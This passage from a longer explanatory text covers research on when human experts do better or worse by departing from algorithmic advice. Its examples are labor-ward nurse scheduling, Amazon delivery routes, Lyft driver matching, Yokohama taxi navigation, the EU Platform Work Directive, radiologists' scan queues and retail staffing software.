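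Now D, E and F arrive, dilated 5, 6 and 2 centimeters. If the classifier has learned to put the woman furthest along first, E wins both her comparisons, D wins one and F wins none, so the software recommends E. Trained on so few decisions, the classifier could easily have learned a different rule, and a real ward has many more features to consider.

Some features, such as the share of nurses who are free, are the same for every option. They would cancel out in the subtraction, so the method adds them separately, which lets the classifier learn rules that apply only on busy days. A second classifier predicts whether the expert would act at all, since a nurse may prefer to keep the last bed empty for now. Because the software compares two options at a time, it can learn from decisions about three patients and then rank twenty.

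### Advice for resource nurses

On a labor ward, the resource nurse assigns each patient a ward, a bed and a nurse. The resource nurse can also call in more staff, or delay planned inductions and cesareans when the floor is busy. A labor nurse can generally care for two patients, but only one if that patient is pushing. With about ten nurses, 20 rooms and 20 patients, there are far too many possible 12-hour plans for a computer to check them all.

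Gombolay's team spent a year developing a simulation of this job with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Seven resource nurses played it for two and a half hours in total, which covered 60 simulated hours and produced more than 3,000 decisions for the software to learn from.

Fifteen other labor nurses then played the simulation with advice. Whenever a patient arrived, the software recommended one of six wards, a bed there and a nurse. The player could accept the recommendation, which the simulation would then carry out, or reject it and choose for herself. Each nurse played once with good advice and once with bad. For bad advice, the software recommended the option it scored lowest. Some of these recommendations were impossible to follow, and the rest were just poor.

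The nurses accepted 114 of 129 good recommendations and rejected 112 of 127 bad ones, or 88 percent of each. The rejections matter because a nurse who accepted everything would also have accepted all the good advice. But the bad recommendations included the impossible ones, such as using an occupied bed, which any nurse should notice. Software in real use would also rarely recommend the option it ranked last. Distinguishing its best option from a slightly worse one would be a harder test for nurses.

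The study measured how often nurses agreed with software that had learned from other nurses. The patients were simulated, so the study couldn't test whether real women would have waited less or had fewer complications. If the hospital's nurses all tend to overload the most capable colleague, the software will learn to recommend her and the nurses will probably accept the recommendation. Some of the 15 good recommendations they rejected may have been better than what they did instead.

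Agreement is still a sensible first test, because nurses are unlikely to use a tool whose advice looks wrong to them. It also isn't easy to achieve. Gombolay and colleagues mention PTIME, an assistant for scheduling meetings, whose users accepted only 60 percent of its suggestions after about a decade of work. Gombolay et al. (2018), in *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care*, later tried a robot assistant with resource nurses on a real labor floor, but this pilot demonstration did not test its effect on patients.

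### The Amazon and MIT routing challenge

Amazon's delivery drivers often depart from the computed routes it gives them. According to the company, drivers know which roads are hard to navigate, where they can park and which stops go well together. In 2021 Amazon and MIT ran the Last Mile Routing Research Challenge, which asked teams to predict the order in which experienced drivers had made their stops. *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022) reports that 229 teams entered and 48 qualified to submit a final model.

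The teams received 6,112 past routes from 17 US depots, with an average of 148 stops each. Amazon had rated 2,718 of these routes "High" quality, 3,292 "Medium" and 102 "Low", for reasons it didn't disclose. The organizers kept another 3,072 routes, all of high quality, for the final scoring. Cook, Held and Helsgaun (2021) describe the data and their winning entry in *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing*.

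The score combines two ways of comparing the predicted order with the driver's:

score = sequence deviation × (travel-time distance ÷ number of edits)

Sequence deviation uses only each stop's position in the sequence. The part in brackets is based on the edits needed to turn one order into the other and accounts for travel time, so mixing up two neighboring houses raises the score less than mixing up two at opposite ends of town. A perfect match scores 0, and random orders average about 0.92.

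Cook and colleagues compared 1,107 high-quality routes with the fastest possible ones, based on Amazon's estimated travel times. The drivers' routes took about 23 minutes (12.9 percent) longer. Drivers may have used some of that time to get easier parking or avoid a bad junction, and some may have been wasted, but the data don't show how much of each.

### Predicting the order of the zones

Amazon divides its stops into zones, and an average route has about 20 zones with seven stops each. Drivers usually finished one zone before starting the next. Keeping zones together makes the fastest route only 3.5 percent longer, so it accounts for about a quarter of the drivers' extra time.

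The winning team still had to predict the order of the zones. For each new route, its program chose one past route from the same depot as a model. To score each candidate, it counted the zones the two routes shared, then multiplied by 2 if the past route was rated High, 1.5 if Medium and 1 if Low. A High route with 9 shared zones (18 points) would therefore beat a Medium route with 11 (16.5 points). The program then tried to put the shared zones in the same order as in the past route.

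It also used patterns in the zone labels. One driver visited A-2.1D, A-2.2D and A-2.3D, then came back through A-2.3C, A-2.2C and A-2.1C, rather like someone mowing a lawn. The program turned such patterns into preferences and searched for a short route that broke as few of them as possible. On the 1,107 routes, each addition brought the prediction closer to what drivers did:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
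| Fastest route | 0.070 |
| Fastest route that keeps zones together | 0.049 |
| Plus zone order from a past route | 0.033 |
| Plus patterns in the zone labels | 0.020 |
| Using the driver's real zone order | 0.005 |

The last row is a benchmark, because nobody knows the driver's real order in advance. On the hidden routes the team scored 0.0248, ahead of the second-placed team's 0.0353. Its program had no neural network and used only 109 seconds of the 12 hours allowed for learning from the data. *Learn Global and Optimize Local* (2021) divides the problem in a similar way, learning the order of zones from past routes and then arranging the stops inside each zone.

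The runners-up, Xiaotong Guo, Baichuan Mo and Qingyi Wang, report in *Amazon Last-Mile Delivery Trajectory Prediction Using Hierarchical TSP with Customized Cost Matrix* (2023) that a prediction that put the zones in the right order but shuffled the stops within each zone would score around 0.02. A program could therefore do about as well as the winner without knowing anything about individual stops. But the knowledge Amazon said it wanted, about parking and awkward streets, is mostly about individual stops. Cook and colleagues couldn't learn much of it because few stops or streets appear in the data more than once.

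It isn't clear that the zone order came from the drivers. They started from a route that Amazon's software had computed, and Guo, Mo and Wang say most drivers follow Amazon's navigation. Cook and colleagues think Amazon's algorithms likely produced the large-scale patterns, while drivers made local adjustments. If so, the winning program mainly learned to imitate Amazon's software. Checking this would require the routes Amazon originally proposed, which it did not release.

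The scoring rule also doesn't measure the quality of a route. *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) criticizes the challenge for leaving out the total cost of the route, one of the industry's main concerns. A team that found a route 20 minutes faster, with equally easy parking, would have got a worse score than one that copied the driver's detours. This makes sense for predicting what drivers do, but a company that wants better routes also needs to measure time, safety and missed deliveries.

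### Turning choices into rules

A scheduler that copies a past route can't tell a manager why the route goes that way. Holani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models*, try to recover the reasons. Ordinary optimization starts with costs and finds the best plan. Their method, inverse optimization, starts with the plans people chose and looks for costs that would make those plans as close to the best as possible. For Amazon's routes, the cost has two parts:

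cost of going from one zone to the next = learned travel cost − reward for staying in the same cluster of zones

If the learned reward is large, drivers behave as though they dislike leaving a cluster before finishing it. On 3,072 test routes, a model based on distance alone scored 0.0633, where lower is better. Learning the travel costs reduced this to 0.0571, and adding the cluster rewards reduced it to 0.0533. That is still about twice the winning score from 2021, but a manager can read the rule, ask drivers about it and remove it if it has no purpose.

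Holani and colleagues also tested the method on artificial shift schedules. The simulated planner granted one worker's wish for early shifts only when demand was fairly low. The method approximately recovered this pattern, although the researchers had specified in advance what kind of rule to look for. A real planner may follow a rule that nobody thought to include among the candidates.

Planners at a Canadian forestry company adjust the computed schedules of about 110 log trucks by hand, because the software leaves out many of their working rules. In *Learning Implicit Feasibility Constraints for Real-World Routing and Scheduling*, Abdellaoui, Boufous and colleagues (2026) had four years of the company's weekly plans but couldn't learn directly from the planners' changes, because these weren't always logged and the records mixed recurring rules with reactions to closed roads and broken equipment.

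The researchers therefore asked the planners which kinds of rules they used most often. They imposed five such rules on the computed plans, for example that certain trucks can't visit a certain part of the forest, and trained their models on the results. The planners confirmed that the new plans were realistic. The researchers then had the scheduler minimize:

transport cost + λ × departures from the planners' predicted choices

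λ sets how much weight the planners' predicted choices get. At zero, the predictions have no effect, and at a high value the scheduler follows them even when that is expensive. A combination of three models satisfied the rules in later weeks at a lower extra cost than any of the models alone. This result is useful, but the researchers had added the rules themselves, so it doesn't show that the models could have found the same rules in the company's own records.

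Other researchers are trying to account for differences between people. *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning* (2026) estimates a range of likely preferences instead of a single typical one, though its tests so far use simulated drivers and riders. The method could help on a ward where one nurse fills the rooms near the desk first and another keeps them free for emergencies. Both strategies may work, but mixing them could be worse than using either one.

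### Habits, mistakes and luck

Software that imitates experts treats whatever they did as the right answer. Random mistakes do limited damage because they partly cancel out. When Gombolay and colleagues trained their software on an artificial expert that chose at random a fifth of the time, 15 schedules were enough for it to identify the right task at least 90 percent of the time on average. Shared habits don't cancel out, so if every nurse avoids a distant room to save walking, the software will learn to avoid it too, much as Alibaba's software could learn its packers' habits.

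One reply is to give more weight to decisions that turned out well. Gombolay and colleagues tried a simple version of this in a naval training game, in which players launch decoys to draw missiles away from their ship. They trained the software only on games in which the player had stopped every missile. The software averaged 87,540 points against 74,728 for the human players, and beat the human average in 12 of 16 scenarios. So software that imitates people can do better than the average person if it learns from successful examples, though it may still do worse than the best players.

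Most workplaces have nothing as clear as the score the game gives every player. The winning team in the routing challenge gave routes rated High twice the weight of those rated Low without knowing what the ratings meant. If Amazon rated routes partly on how closely drivers followed its plan, the program would have learned more about the plan and less about the drivers' own choices because of the extra weight. Good results can also come from luck, such as light traffic, so a company should compare routes driven in similar conditions.

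Gombolay and colleagues suggest weighting examples by how reliable each expert is. This would require measuring that reliability first, which would be especially hard on a labor ward because a patient's outcome depends on much more than which bed she got.

An optimizer can also correct the experts' mistakes. Gombolay and colleagues used the learned schedule as a first guess and had conventional optimization software improve on it. In the missile game, this method found the best solution 4.6 to 9.5 times faster on average than the conventional software alone, even with twice as many missiles as in the training examples. The final schedule doesn't depend on the experts having been right, but the method needs a formula for what counts as good. The game has such a formula, but the staff of the Canadian hospital couldn't agree on whether waiting time or urgency should come first.

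### Missing facts and old data

Better weighting doesn't help if the fact behind a decision isn't in the data. One room on the Boston ward had cardiac monitoring equipment, but the researchers didn't know this when they began the test, so the software sometimes recommended a less suitable room for patients with heart problems. The researchers learned about the equipment from the nurses, and adding it as a feature would be easy. Learning to defer might not have caught the problem, because a model can assign high confidence to its choice even when the data don't mention the equipment.

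Software can also miss an option altogether. According to *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026), models that choose among complete routes depend on which candidate routes they are given. If a driver's shortcut through a car park isn't on the list, such a model can't recommend it, however much it is trained.

Even a model that imitates experts well can become outdated. The forestry planners' rules change with the seasons, and Amazon could redraw its zones at any time. Abdellaoui and colleagues sensibly tested their models on later weeks than the ones they trained on. Retraining on recent decisions can help, but once workers start following the software's advice, those decisions partly reflect its recommendations. A driver who accepts a route because it is on her screen adds another example in its favor to the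 training data, even if she would never have chosen it herself. A company could reduce this problem by letting experienced drivers order the stops on a sample of routes before they see a recommendation, and training on those routes.

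## Ride-hail and taxi dispatch: local knowledge the platform does not use

A ride-hail driver could know the city better than the software does and still make the service worse by acting on what she knows. If she turns down a trip, the platform has to send another driver, who may be further away, whereas a delivery driver who reorders her stops mostly affects her own route. The best evidence on drivers' knowledge comes from taxi drivers who search the streets for passengers, and only part of that skill is useful to a driver who gets her trips from an app.

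### How batch matching works

Every few seconds, the American ride-hail company Lyft gathers all the requests that don't yet have a driver and all the available drivers, and decides on the matches together. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, call this batch matching. Each possible pair of a rider and a driver gets a value, and the software looks for the set of pairs with the highest total:

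total value = sum of the values of the chosen pairs, with each rider and each driver in at most one pair

In their example, Rider 1 requests a trip at 6:00 and Rider 2 at 6:01. Two drivers are free, and the table shows how many minutes each driver would need to reach each rider.

| | Driver A | Driver B |
|---|---|---|
| Rider 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Rider 2 | 10 | 5 |

If Lyft matched each rider immediately, Rider 1 would get Driver B, who is nearer, and Driver A would then have to drive 10 minutes to Rider 2, for a total pickup time of 12 minutes. If Lyft waits for the second request and matches both riders together, it can send A to Rider 1 and B to Rider 2, for a total of 8 minutes. When the value of a pair is the negative of its pickup time, the totals are −12 and −8, so the software chooses the second plan.

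That plan gives B the worse trip, assuming both rides pay about the same, because she is 2 minutes from one rider but has to drive 5 minutes to another. A saves 7 minutes, but B can't see that, and it may look to her as though the app overlooked her.

When a platform waits to form a batch, riders take longer to find out who is coming, and some may give up. Batching's advantage over sending the nearest driver is especially large when drivers are scarce, because the nearest one may be far away. Long pickups leave each driver with less time for passengers, which makes drivers even scarcer. Economists call this spiral a "wild goose chase".

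### Adding the value of a location

Where a trip ends also matters, because the driver will be looking for her next passenger there. Since 2021 Lyft's matching has included an estimate of how much an available driver at a given place and time can expect to earn over the next few hours. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 a.m. goes on to earn $300 and another earns $150, the estimate for that place and time is $225. The value of giving a trip to a driver is then:

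value = fare + (1 − p) × (γ^d × V(destination) − V(current location))

V is the estimate of future earnings, and p is the chance that the trip is cancelled. The number γ is a little below 1 and d is the length of the trip, so γ^d makes the destination count for slightly less when the trip is long.

Suppose a rider wants a $30 trip to a place where V is $100 (the figures are invented, and the example ignores discounting and cancellations). Driver C is waiting in a busy district where V is $120, and Driver D is equally close to the rider but on a quiet street where V is $80. Giving the trip to C is worth 30 + 100 − 120 = $10, and giving it to D is worth 30 + 100 − 80 = $50. D gets the trip, even though C may have worked out for herself the best place to wait. C may lose little over a whole evening, since another request will probably come soon, but she can't check that.

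V describes an average driver, so it is the same for a driver who wants to finish near home in an hour and for one who will work until midnight. It does change quickly with demand. In Miami, the estimates rose on New Year's Eve as requests increased and drivers ran short. The software will therefore detect a crowd leaving a concert once people start requesting rides, but a driver parked outside may see the crowd a few minutes earlier.

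Lyft tested the new matching in 2021 by switching it on and off in different periods. Requests that it couldn't match with a driver fell by 13 percent, and rider cancellations fell by 3 percent. The company estimated that the change added more than $30 million a year in revenue. Azagirre and colleagues, nearly all of whom had worked at Lyft, say that drivers benefited too. More completed rides probably meant more paid work overall, but their table of results doesn't include drivers' earnings, so readers can't tell from it whether some drivers earned less. The results are five years old, and Lyft may well have changed the system since.

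### What a driver can decide

A driver can't choose which requests the platform offers her, and Lyft can move her to a different rider after it has already matched her with one. She may still have some choices, depending on the platform and the city:

- Accepting a trip. Refusing is the nearest thing she has to an override, though a bare refusal doesn't tell the platform her reason.
- Seeing the fare and destination first. Without them, she can't use what she knows about the destination, and the freedom to refuse is worth much less.
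- Choosing where to wait. Between trips she can drive to wherever she expects the next request, and platforms may pay her to go where they want more drivers.
- Leaving the suggested route. If she knows that a junction is slow, she can avoid it, which mostly affects her and her passenger.

Platforms can discourage refusals without forbidding them, for example by tying rewards to the acceptance rate, the share of offered trips that a driver accepts. If a platform pays a weekly bonus of $60 for accepting at least 90 of 100 offers, a driver can refuse ten without losing the bonus, but the eleventh refusal costs her $60. A driver who has turned down ten long pickups by Friday would lose the bonus if she refused a trip to a street she thinks is dangerous, because the bonus depends on how many offers she refuses, regardless of why.

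Platform drivers in about a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch that they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) describe this research in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, along with a survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third of those surveyed said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of that group were later cleared of wrongdoing. Human Rights Watch campaigns for stronger protection, and the article doesn't report how many drivers took unsafe rides or how many deactivations followed refusals. But drivers who have seen colleagues lose their accounts by mistake have good reason to be careful about refusing rides, whatever the platform's rules say. A high acceptance rate may therefore partly reflect fear, as with the hotel housekeepers'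 reject button.

In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that the delivery company Deliveroo had unlawfully penalized workers for missing shifts, likewise without considering their reasons. Its system reduced their access to later shifts even if they had been sick or on strike.

### What experienced taxi drivers know

Haggag, McManus and Paci (2017), in *Learning by Driving*, studied taxi drivers in New York City, whose pay depends closely on how well they find customers. New drivers did worse than experienced ones, and the gap was larger in difficult situations. Drivers also benefited from experience in particular neighborhoods, so at least some of what they learned was local knowledge rather than general skill.

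The *Online Appendix to Learning by Driving* has estimates for two alternative samples of drivers. On her first shift, a new driver's hourly fares were about 8 percent below an experienced driver's in one sample and about 10 percent below in the other. Her hourly fares rose by roughly 1 to 4 percent each time she doubled her total number of shifts, depending on the statistical model. A driver would therefore gain about as much between her first and second shifts as between her 50th and 100th. One sample includes only drivers who appear in every month after they started, which makes it less likely that the improvement comes from weaker drivers quitting.

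A Japanese trial tested whether software could supply some of this knowledge. In December 2019 a tech company gave about 500 taxi drivers in Yokohama free use of AI Navi, an app that predicts demand and suggests a route for an empty taxi. *AI, Skill, and Productivity* (Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2022) analyzed 62,309 searches for a passenger by 520 drivers. Drivers decided when to turn the app on. They used it in only 5 percent of searches, and 319 never tried it.

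Searches took 15.6 minutes on average with the app and 11.7 minutes without it. But drivers tended to turn it on when passengers were hard to find, so these averages make the app look worse than it was. The researchers therefore compared each driver's searches with and without the app, adjusting for the district and for how busy each hour was. They measured skill by how quickly each driver had found passengers in the previous two months.

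| Drivers | Change in search time with the app |
|---|---|
| All | −5.1% |
| Least skilled third | −7.4% |
| Middle third | −6.1% |
| Most skilled third | −0.2% |

The company didn't randomize who used the app or when, so an unmeasured difference could still have affected the results. But Kanazawa and colleagues got similar results from a second method, which relied partly on whether the previous passenger got out in a part of the city that the driver didn't know well. The estimate for the most skilled third of drivers is imprecise, so the app may have helped or hindered them a little.

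The more skilled drivers seem to have gained less from the app because they already knew most of what it could tell them, rather than because they ignored its advice. When the app was on, the more skilled half followed 64 percent of its suggested routes, and the less skilled half followed 62 percent. Drivers also get fairly quick feedback when looking for passengers, which is one of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition, although they never learn how long they would have waited on a different street.

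Even so, the app closed only about 14 percent of the gap between the most and least skilled thirds of drivers. Some of the rest may come from habits such as stopping at the front of the line at a red light, where people can see the taxi, or not driving right behind another empty one. Ride-hail drivers gain little from either habit because their passengers book through the platform. The skill gap is therefore probably smaller in ride-hail than among Yokohama's taxi drivers, though neither taxi study measured this.

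These results would support letting drivers with a good record ignore advice about where to wait, while encouraging the others to try it. Kanazawa and colleagues published the study in *Management Science* in 2026, but the app's forecasts date from 2019, so the results don't show that the best drivers beat today's software. A newer system might help the most skilled drivers too.

### One driver's gain and other people's waits

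Both taxi studies measure how well individual drivers do, and part of that success may come at the expense of other drivers. The Yokohama trial covered about 6 percent of the city's taxi drivers. If the app sends one of them to a passenger another driver would have picked up two minutes later, the other driver has to search longer. Much of the benefit could disappear if everyone used the app, unless quicker pickups persuaded more people to take taxis.

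The conflict is clearer in Lyft's example. If B refuses the 5-minute pickup and gets Rider 1 instead, she saves 3 minutes, but A drives 10 minutes to Rider 2 instead of 3 to Rider 1. Rider 1 waits a minute less and Rider 2 waits 5 minutes more. If every driver could insist on the nearest rider, Lyft would lose the advantage of batch matching.

B's refusal could still be right if she knew that a bridge on the way to Rider 2 was closed. Suppose the detour means she needs 12 minutes to reach Rider 2, and A's routes don't cross the bridge. The total pickup time for the original plan would then be 3 + 12 = 15 minutes instead of the expected 8, while swapping the riders would bring the total down to 12. Swapping is better whenever B's real pickup time is more than 9 minutes, so a delay that turns 5 minutes into 8 wouldn't justify changing the match.

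B knows about the bridge and the platform has the other three pickup times, so finding the best match takes information from both. If she just refuses the trip, the platform may offer it to another driver on the wrong side of the river. A button for reporting a closed road would be more useful, because the software could redo the match and stop sending other drivers that way. The platform could also pay drivers more for long pickups, so that B would have less reason to refuse a trip that is bad for her but good for everyone else.

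Refusals can also leave a whole neighborhood with poor service. If drivers independently turn down one in ten requests from one area and half of those from another, the chance that the first three drivers all refuse a request is 0.1 percent in the first area and 12.5 percent in the second. This can happen because of prejudice, but also when each driver has an understandable reason, such as a long drive back without a passenger. Hiding destinations would prevent some of these refusals, but drivers could still avoid certain pickup points, and those with a real safety concern would have less information for judging the risk.

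Requiring drivers to accept every trip wouldn't fully solve the problem, because Lyft's formula also favors rides that end in busy places. All else equal, a $30 trip to an area where V is $60 scores $40 less than one to an area where V is $100. When there aren't enough drivers, a rider going home to a quiet suburb is therefore more likely to get no ride, even if no driver refuses her. The 13 percent drop in unmatched requests is an average, and the published results don't break it down by neighborhood. A platform that worries about refusals should check its matching for the same pattern, and could set a maximum waiting time for every area.

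### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, sets rules for companies that use automated systems to organize work through apps. Its rules on algorithms cover decisions about who gets access to work as well as decisions about pay and accounts. Among other things, platforms must:

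- tell workers the main factors behind automated decisions, how much each one counts and how the worker's own behavior affects the result;
- evaluate the effects of these decisions on workers at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part;
- employ enough trained people to oversee the systems, with the authority to override automated decisions and protection from dismissal for doing so;
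- have a human being make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account;
- explain an automated decision if the worker asks, and answer a request for review in writing within two weeks.

The platform's staff hold the power to override. The directive gives drivers no right to change a match or refuse a trip without consequences, and a reply within two weeks would come too late to help B at 6:01. The review could help with longer-lasting problems, such as a driver who suspects she has been getting fewer offers since she refused some trips. The platform should already have told her whether refusals count against her. Explaining a single match would be harder, because a truthful explanation would require telling B that Driver A would have taken 10 minutes to reach Rider 2.

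Some protections depend on a driver's legal status. Most of the rules on algorithms cover self-employed drivers, but the right to explanation and review excludes "business users" as another EU regulation defines them, which may leave out some of these drivers. A ban on using automated systems to put undue pressure on workers, which might apply to a harsh acceptance-rate rule, covers only those with an employment relationship. The European Union also requires a legal presumption of employment where the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls the work, and the platform must then prove otherwise. Penalties for refusing trips could be one of those facts, so a platform may have a legal reason to make refusal easier.

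A directive generally binds companies only once a country has written it into national law. Only four of the 27 member states (Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia) did so by the deadline of December 2, 2026, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), a Hungarian summary of EUobserver's count. The EUobserver article, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026), also reports that unions fear other countries will use the process to weaken existing labor laws. Simet and Bacciarelli listed only three the day before the deadline, leaving out Lithuania.

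Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive, and about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Germany had no draft law in late September, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026), and was still among eight countries without one at the start of December. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". Drivers still have some protection in countries that missed the deadline, such as the Netherlands, where regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for firing drivers through automated systems.

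## Radiologists' queues and store rosters: what happened when people overrode the system

Most of the companies described so far have published little about what happens when people depart from a schedule, but researchers have measured the effects at a large radiology practice and a grocery chain. Radiologists who read their scans out of order worked more slowly, while store managers could make their stores more productive by overriding the staffing software.

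### Reading scans out of order

The radiology practice gave each doctor a queue of scans and expected them to read the oldest first, but let them pick a different one. Ibanez, Clark and colleagues (2018) analyzed 2.4 million diagnoses from the practice in *Discretionary Task Ordering*. Zipkin (2017) reports in *Flexibility Can Actually Hurt Your Productivity* that doctors departed from the order more than 42 percent of the time. They did so more often as they gained experience and when the queue was longer or more varied.

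Doctors tended to group similar scans, for example by reading several X-rays in a row, and to choose scans they expected to finish quickly. The scans they read out of order took 13 percent longer, although both habits sound efficient. Health Imaging quotes the researchers' estimate that keeping to the queue would have saved 2,494 hours a year and raised the practice's annual profit by 3 percent.

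### Separating the choice from the scan

Doctors choose which scans to move, so simply comparing the reordered scans with the rest would be misleading. If doctors move quick wrist X-rays forward and leave long abdominal scans where they are, the reordered scans will take less time on average even if reordering wastes time. The researchers adjusted for the type of scan, the number of images, the doctor, the state of the queue and how far the doctor was into her shift. However, a doctor may notice something about a scan that these records don't contain.

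The researchers therefore also used the fact that scans reached the doctors' queues at random. Suppose two doctors each have a chest X-ray at the front. By chance, one also has a quick wrist X-ray further back, while the other has only long scans. The first doctor is more tempted to skip ahead. Over millions of scans, the researchers could use such chance differences, which economists call an instrument, to estimate how skipping ahead affects reading time.

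The method assumes that a tempting queue changes reading time only by making the doctor skip ahead. That is plausible, but not exactly right if she sometimes considers reading the wrist X-ray first and then reads the chest X-ray after all. The time she spends deciding would make skipping appear to add slightly more reading time than it does.

The online appendix by Ibanez and colleagues gives separate estimates for the two habits. The table converts one set of them into percentages for a doctor with no earlier scans on record. The percentages are relative to a similar scan that she reads in its turn and that is neither the quickest in the queue nor the same type as the one before.

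| What the doctor reads next | Change in reading time |
|---|---|
| Next in the queue, same type as the last scan | −1% |
| Out of order, same type as the last scan | +5% |
| Out of order, neither quickest nor same type | +8% |
| Out of order, the quickest in the queue | +14% |

A quick scan read out of turn still takes less time than a long one, but it takes 14 percent longer than a similar scan read in its turn. Reading two scans of the same type in a row saves a little time if the queue happens to deliver them that way, but a doctor who searches for a match loses more time than she gains.

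The appendix contains little evidence that she makes up the time later in the shift. The share of earlier scans that a doctor had read out of order made practically no difference to her current speed. After she read the quickest scan in the queue, the next one also took about 3 percent longer.

### The time it takes to choose

The most likely explanation is that choosing takes time. Suppose a scan takes 3 minutes to read and ten are waiting (the numbers are invented). If the doctor spends 1.5 seconds on each line of the list, she needs 15 seconds to find another X-ray of the same type. Reading two in a row saves her 1 percent, or just under 2 seconds, so she loses about 13 seconds overall. She may not notice the loss, because the second X-ray feels easier.

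Software could group similar scans before the doctor opens the list, so she would gain the 2 seconds without losing the 15. It would have to avoid delaying an urgent scan to keep similar ones together.

The same reasoning leads to a different answer for hotel housekeepers. A radiologist doesn't walk anywhere between scans, so the order of scans has little effect on the work itself. But a housekeeper who spends 15 seconds thinking about her route might save a 20-minute trip through the hotel. Choosing the order is worth the time when it makes a large difference and there are few options to compare.

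The radiologists were also departing from a simple rule, oldest first, rather than a plan optimized by software. Their result is more striking because a simple rule should be easy to improve on. But the finding is about speed, and a doctor may be right to move a suspected stroke to the front of the queue even if she reads it more slowly.

Another set of records suggests that doctors don't always reorder for the patient's sake. Radiology Business' *Remote radiologists prioritize financial gain when choosing reads* describes a study of more than 2.1 million exams from 62 hospitals between 2014 and 2017. The 115 radiologists worked off-site and chose exams from a common pool. Exams marked "expedited" had low medical urgency but mattered to the hospital, for instance because a patient couldn't go home until someone had read the scan. According to Imaging Technology News (2023), letting radiologists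 choose can lengthen the wait for lower-priority images, which keeps beds occupied and raises hospitals' costs.

Software that detects possible emergencies in scans can now reorder a radiologist's queue on its own. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites a review of 38 studies, in which algorithms that moved scans up the list cut turnaround time by 43.7 percent. Those that only displayed a notification, and left the order to the radiologist, cut it by 7.6 percent. The hospitals and diseases in these studies differed, so some of the gap may have other causes. Moving one scan forward also pushes others back, including any emergency the algorithm has missed, which is still an open problem according to the article.

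### Store managers and staffing software

The grocery chain used an AI tool to forecast demand and schedule labor, and its managers could override both the forecasts and the schedules. Caleb Kwon, Ananth Raman and Jorge Tamayo analyzed five years of records from more than 500 stores, according to Harvard Business School's *Publications*. They asked whether head office should give managers this discretion. Amazon faces the same question with its staffing software.

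The store-roster research was more favorable to discretion than the radiologists' results. In *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores*, Kwon (2024) describes research on how managers can increase labor productivity by overriding the scheduling tool. This doesn't mean that every override helps, or that managers who override more often will do better.

Store records have the same selection problem as the scans, because managers tend to override the software on unusual days. Suppose the software expects 500 customers and schedules 10 people. The manager knows about a nearby football match, so she raises the forecast to 600 and schedules 12. Then 640 customers arrive, the lines get long and some people leave. The store does worse than on a normal day, though better than it would have with 10 people, so a simple comparison of days with and without overrides would make her decision look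 like a mistake.

A manager who changes the forecast may know something about the customers, such as the match, while one who changes the schedule may know something about the staff. Another chapter of Kwon's dissertation finds that inconsistent schedules can make employees late or absent more often, even though they may match staffing to demand more closely. If the software moves a cashier's start time every day to follow the forecast, the schedule could fit the forecast perfectly and still leave a register empty. A manager who restores the cashier's usual hours accepts a slightly worse fit in exchange for a better chance that the cashier turns up on time.

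But labor productivity is an imperfect measure of whether an override was good. Suppose a store sells $12,000 of groceries with 100 hours of work, or $120 an hour. If the manager cuts 10 hours and sales fall to $11,000, productivity rises to about $122 an hour. But if wages are $20 an hour and the store keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the goods, the cut saves $200 in wages and loses $300 in earnings from sales.

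### What separates helpful overrides from costly ones

The best experimental evidence on this comes from a large field experiment at a US car parts chain, reported in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan and colleagues, 2025). Allowing people to adjust the forecasts that go into the inventory software raised profits by 4.92 percent on average, with the greatest benefit for products with high margins, little sales history or a large supplier. The result for products with little history makes sense, because the software has less data to learn from and a person may know which cars will soon need the part.

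The experiment also found that better forecasts don't necessarily bring higher profits. If a part earns $50 when it sells and costs $2 to keep on the shelf, a manager who guesses too high loses much less than one who guesses too low. A company that judged overrides only by forecast accuracy would treat the two mistakes as equally bad.

Retail studies differ on whether overrides help. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, from the *Management Science* issue that included the experiment, cites an earlier paper by Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) as an example of people hurting performance by departing from an algorithm's advice. Average effects can differ even between studies that share an author, so it is more useful to know when overrides help than whether they help on average.

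Overrides don't always help, as a study of stocking decisions shows. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* reports that managers' discretion can improve decisions when the model has limited historical data or conditions are uncertain. But the managers supplied independent stores as well as the company's own. When they overrode the model, they chose to stock less than it recommended 7 percent of the time for company stores and 37 percent of the time for independent stores. Their choices for the independent stores matched the owners' preferences but often left out products that would probably have sold.

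The managers may have had a sensible reason for this, since an owner stuck with unsold parts might take her business elsewhere, and a sales model wouldn't include that risk. Still, they overrode the system to suit the owner, not because they had better information about demand, much as Amazon's managers sometimes kept spare workers to protect their own areas.

People also struggle to judge how much their own information is worth. Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), whose paper appears in the same special issue, describe a habit they call naive advice weighting. A person mixes her own forecast with the software's in the same proportion every time:

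final forecast = w × own forecast + (1 − w) × software's forecast

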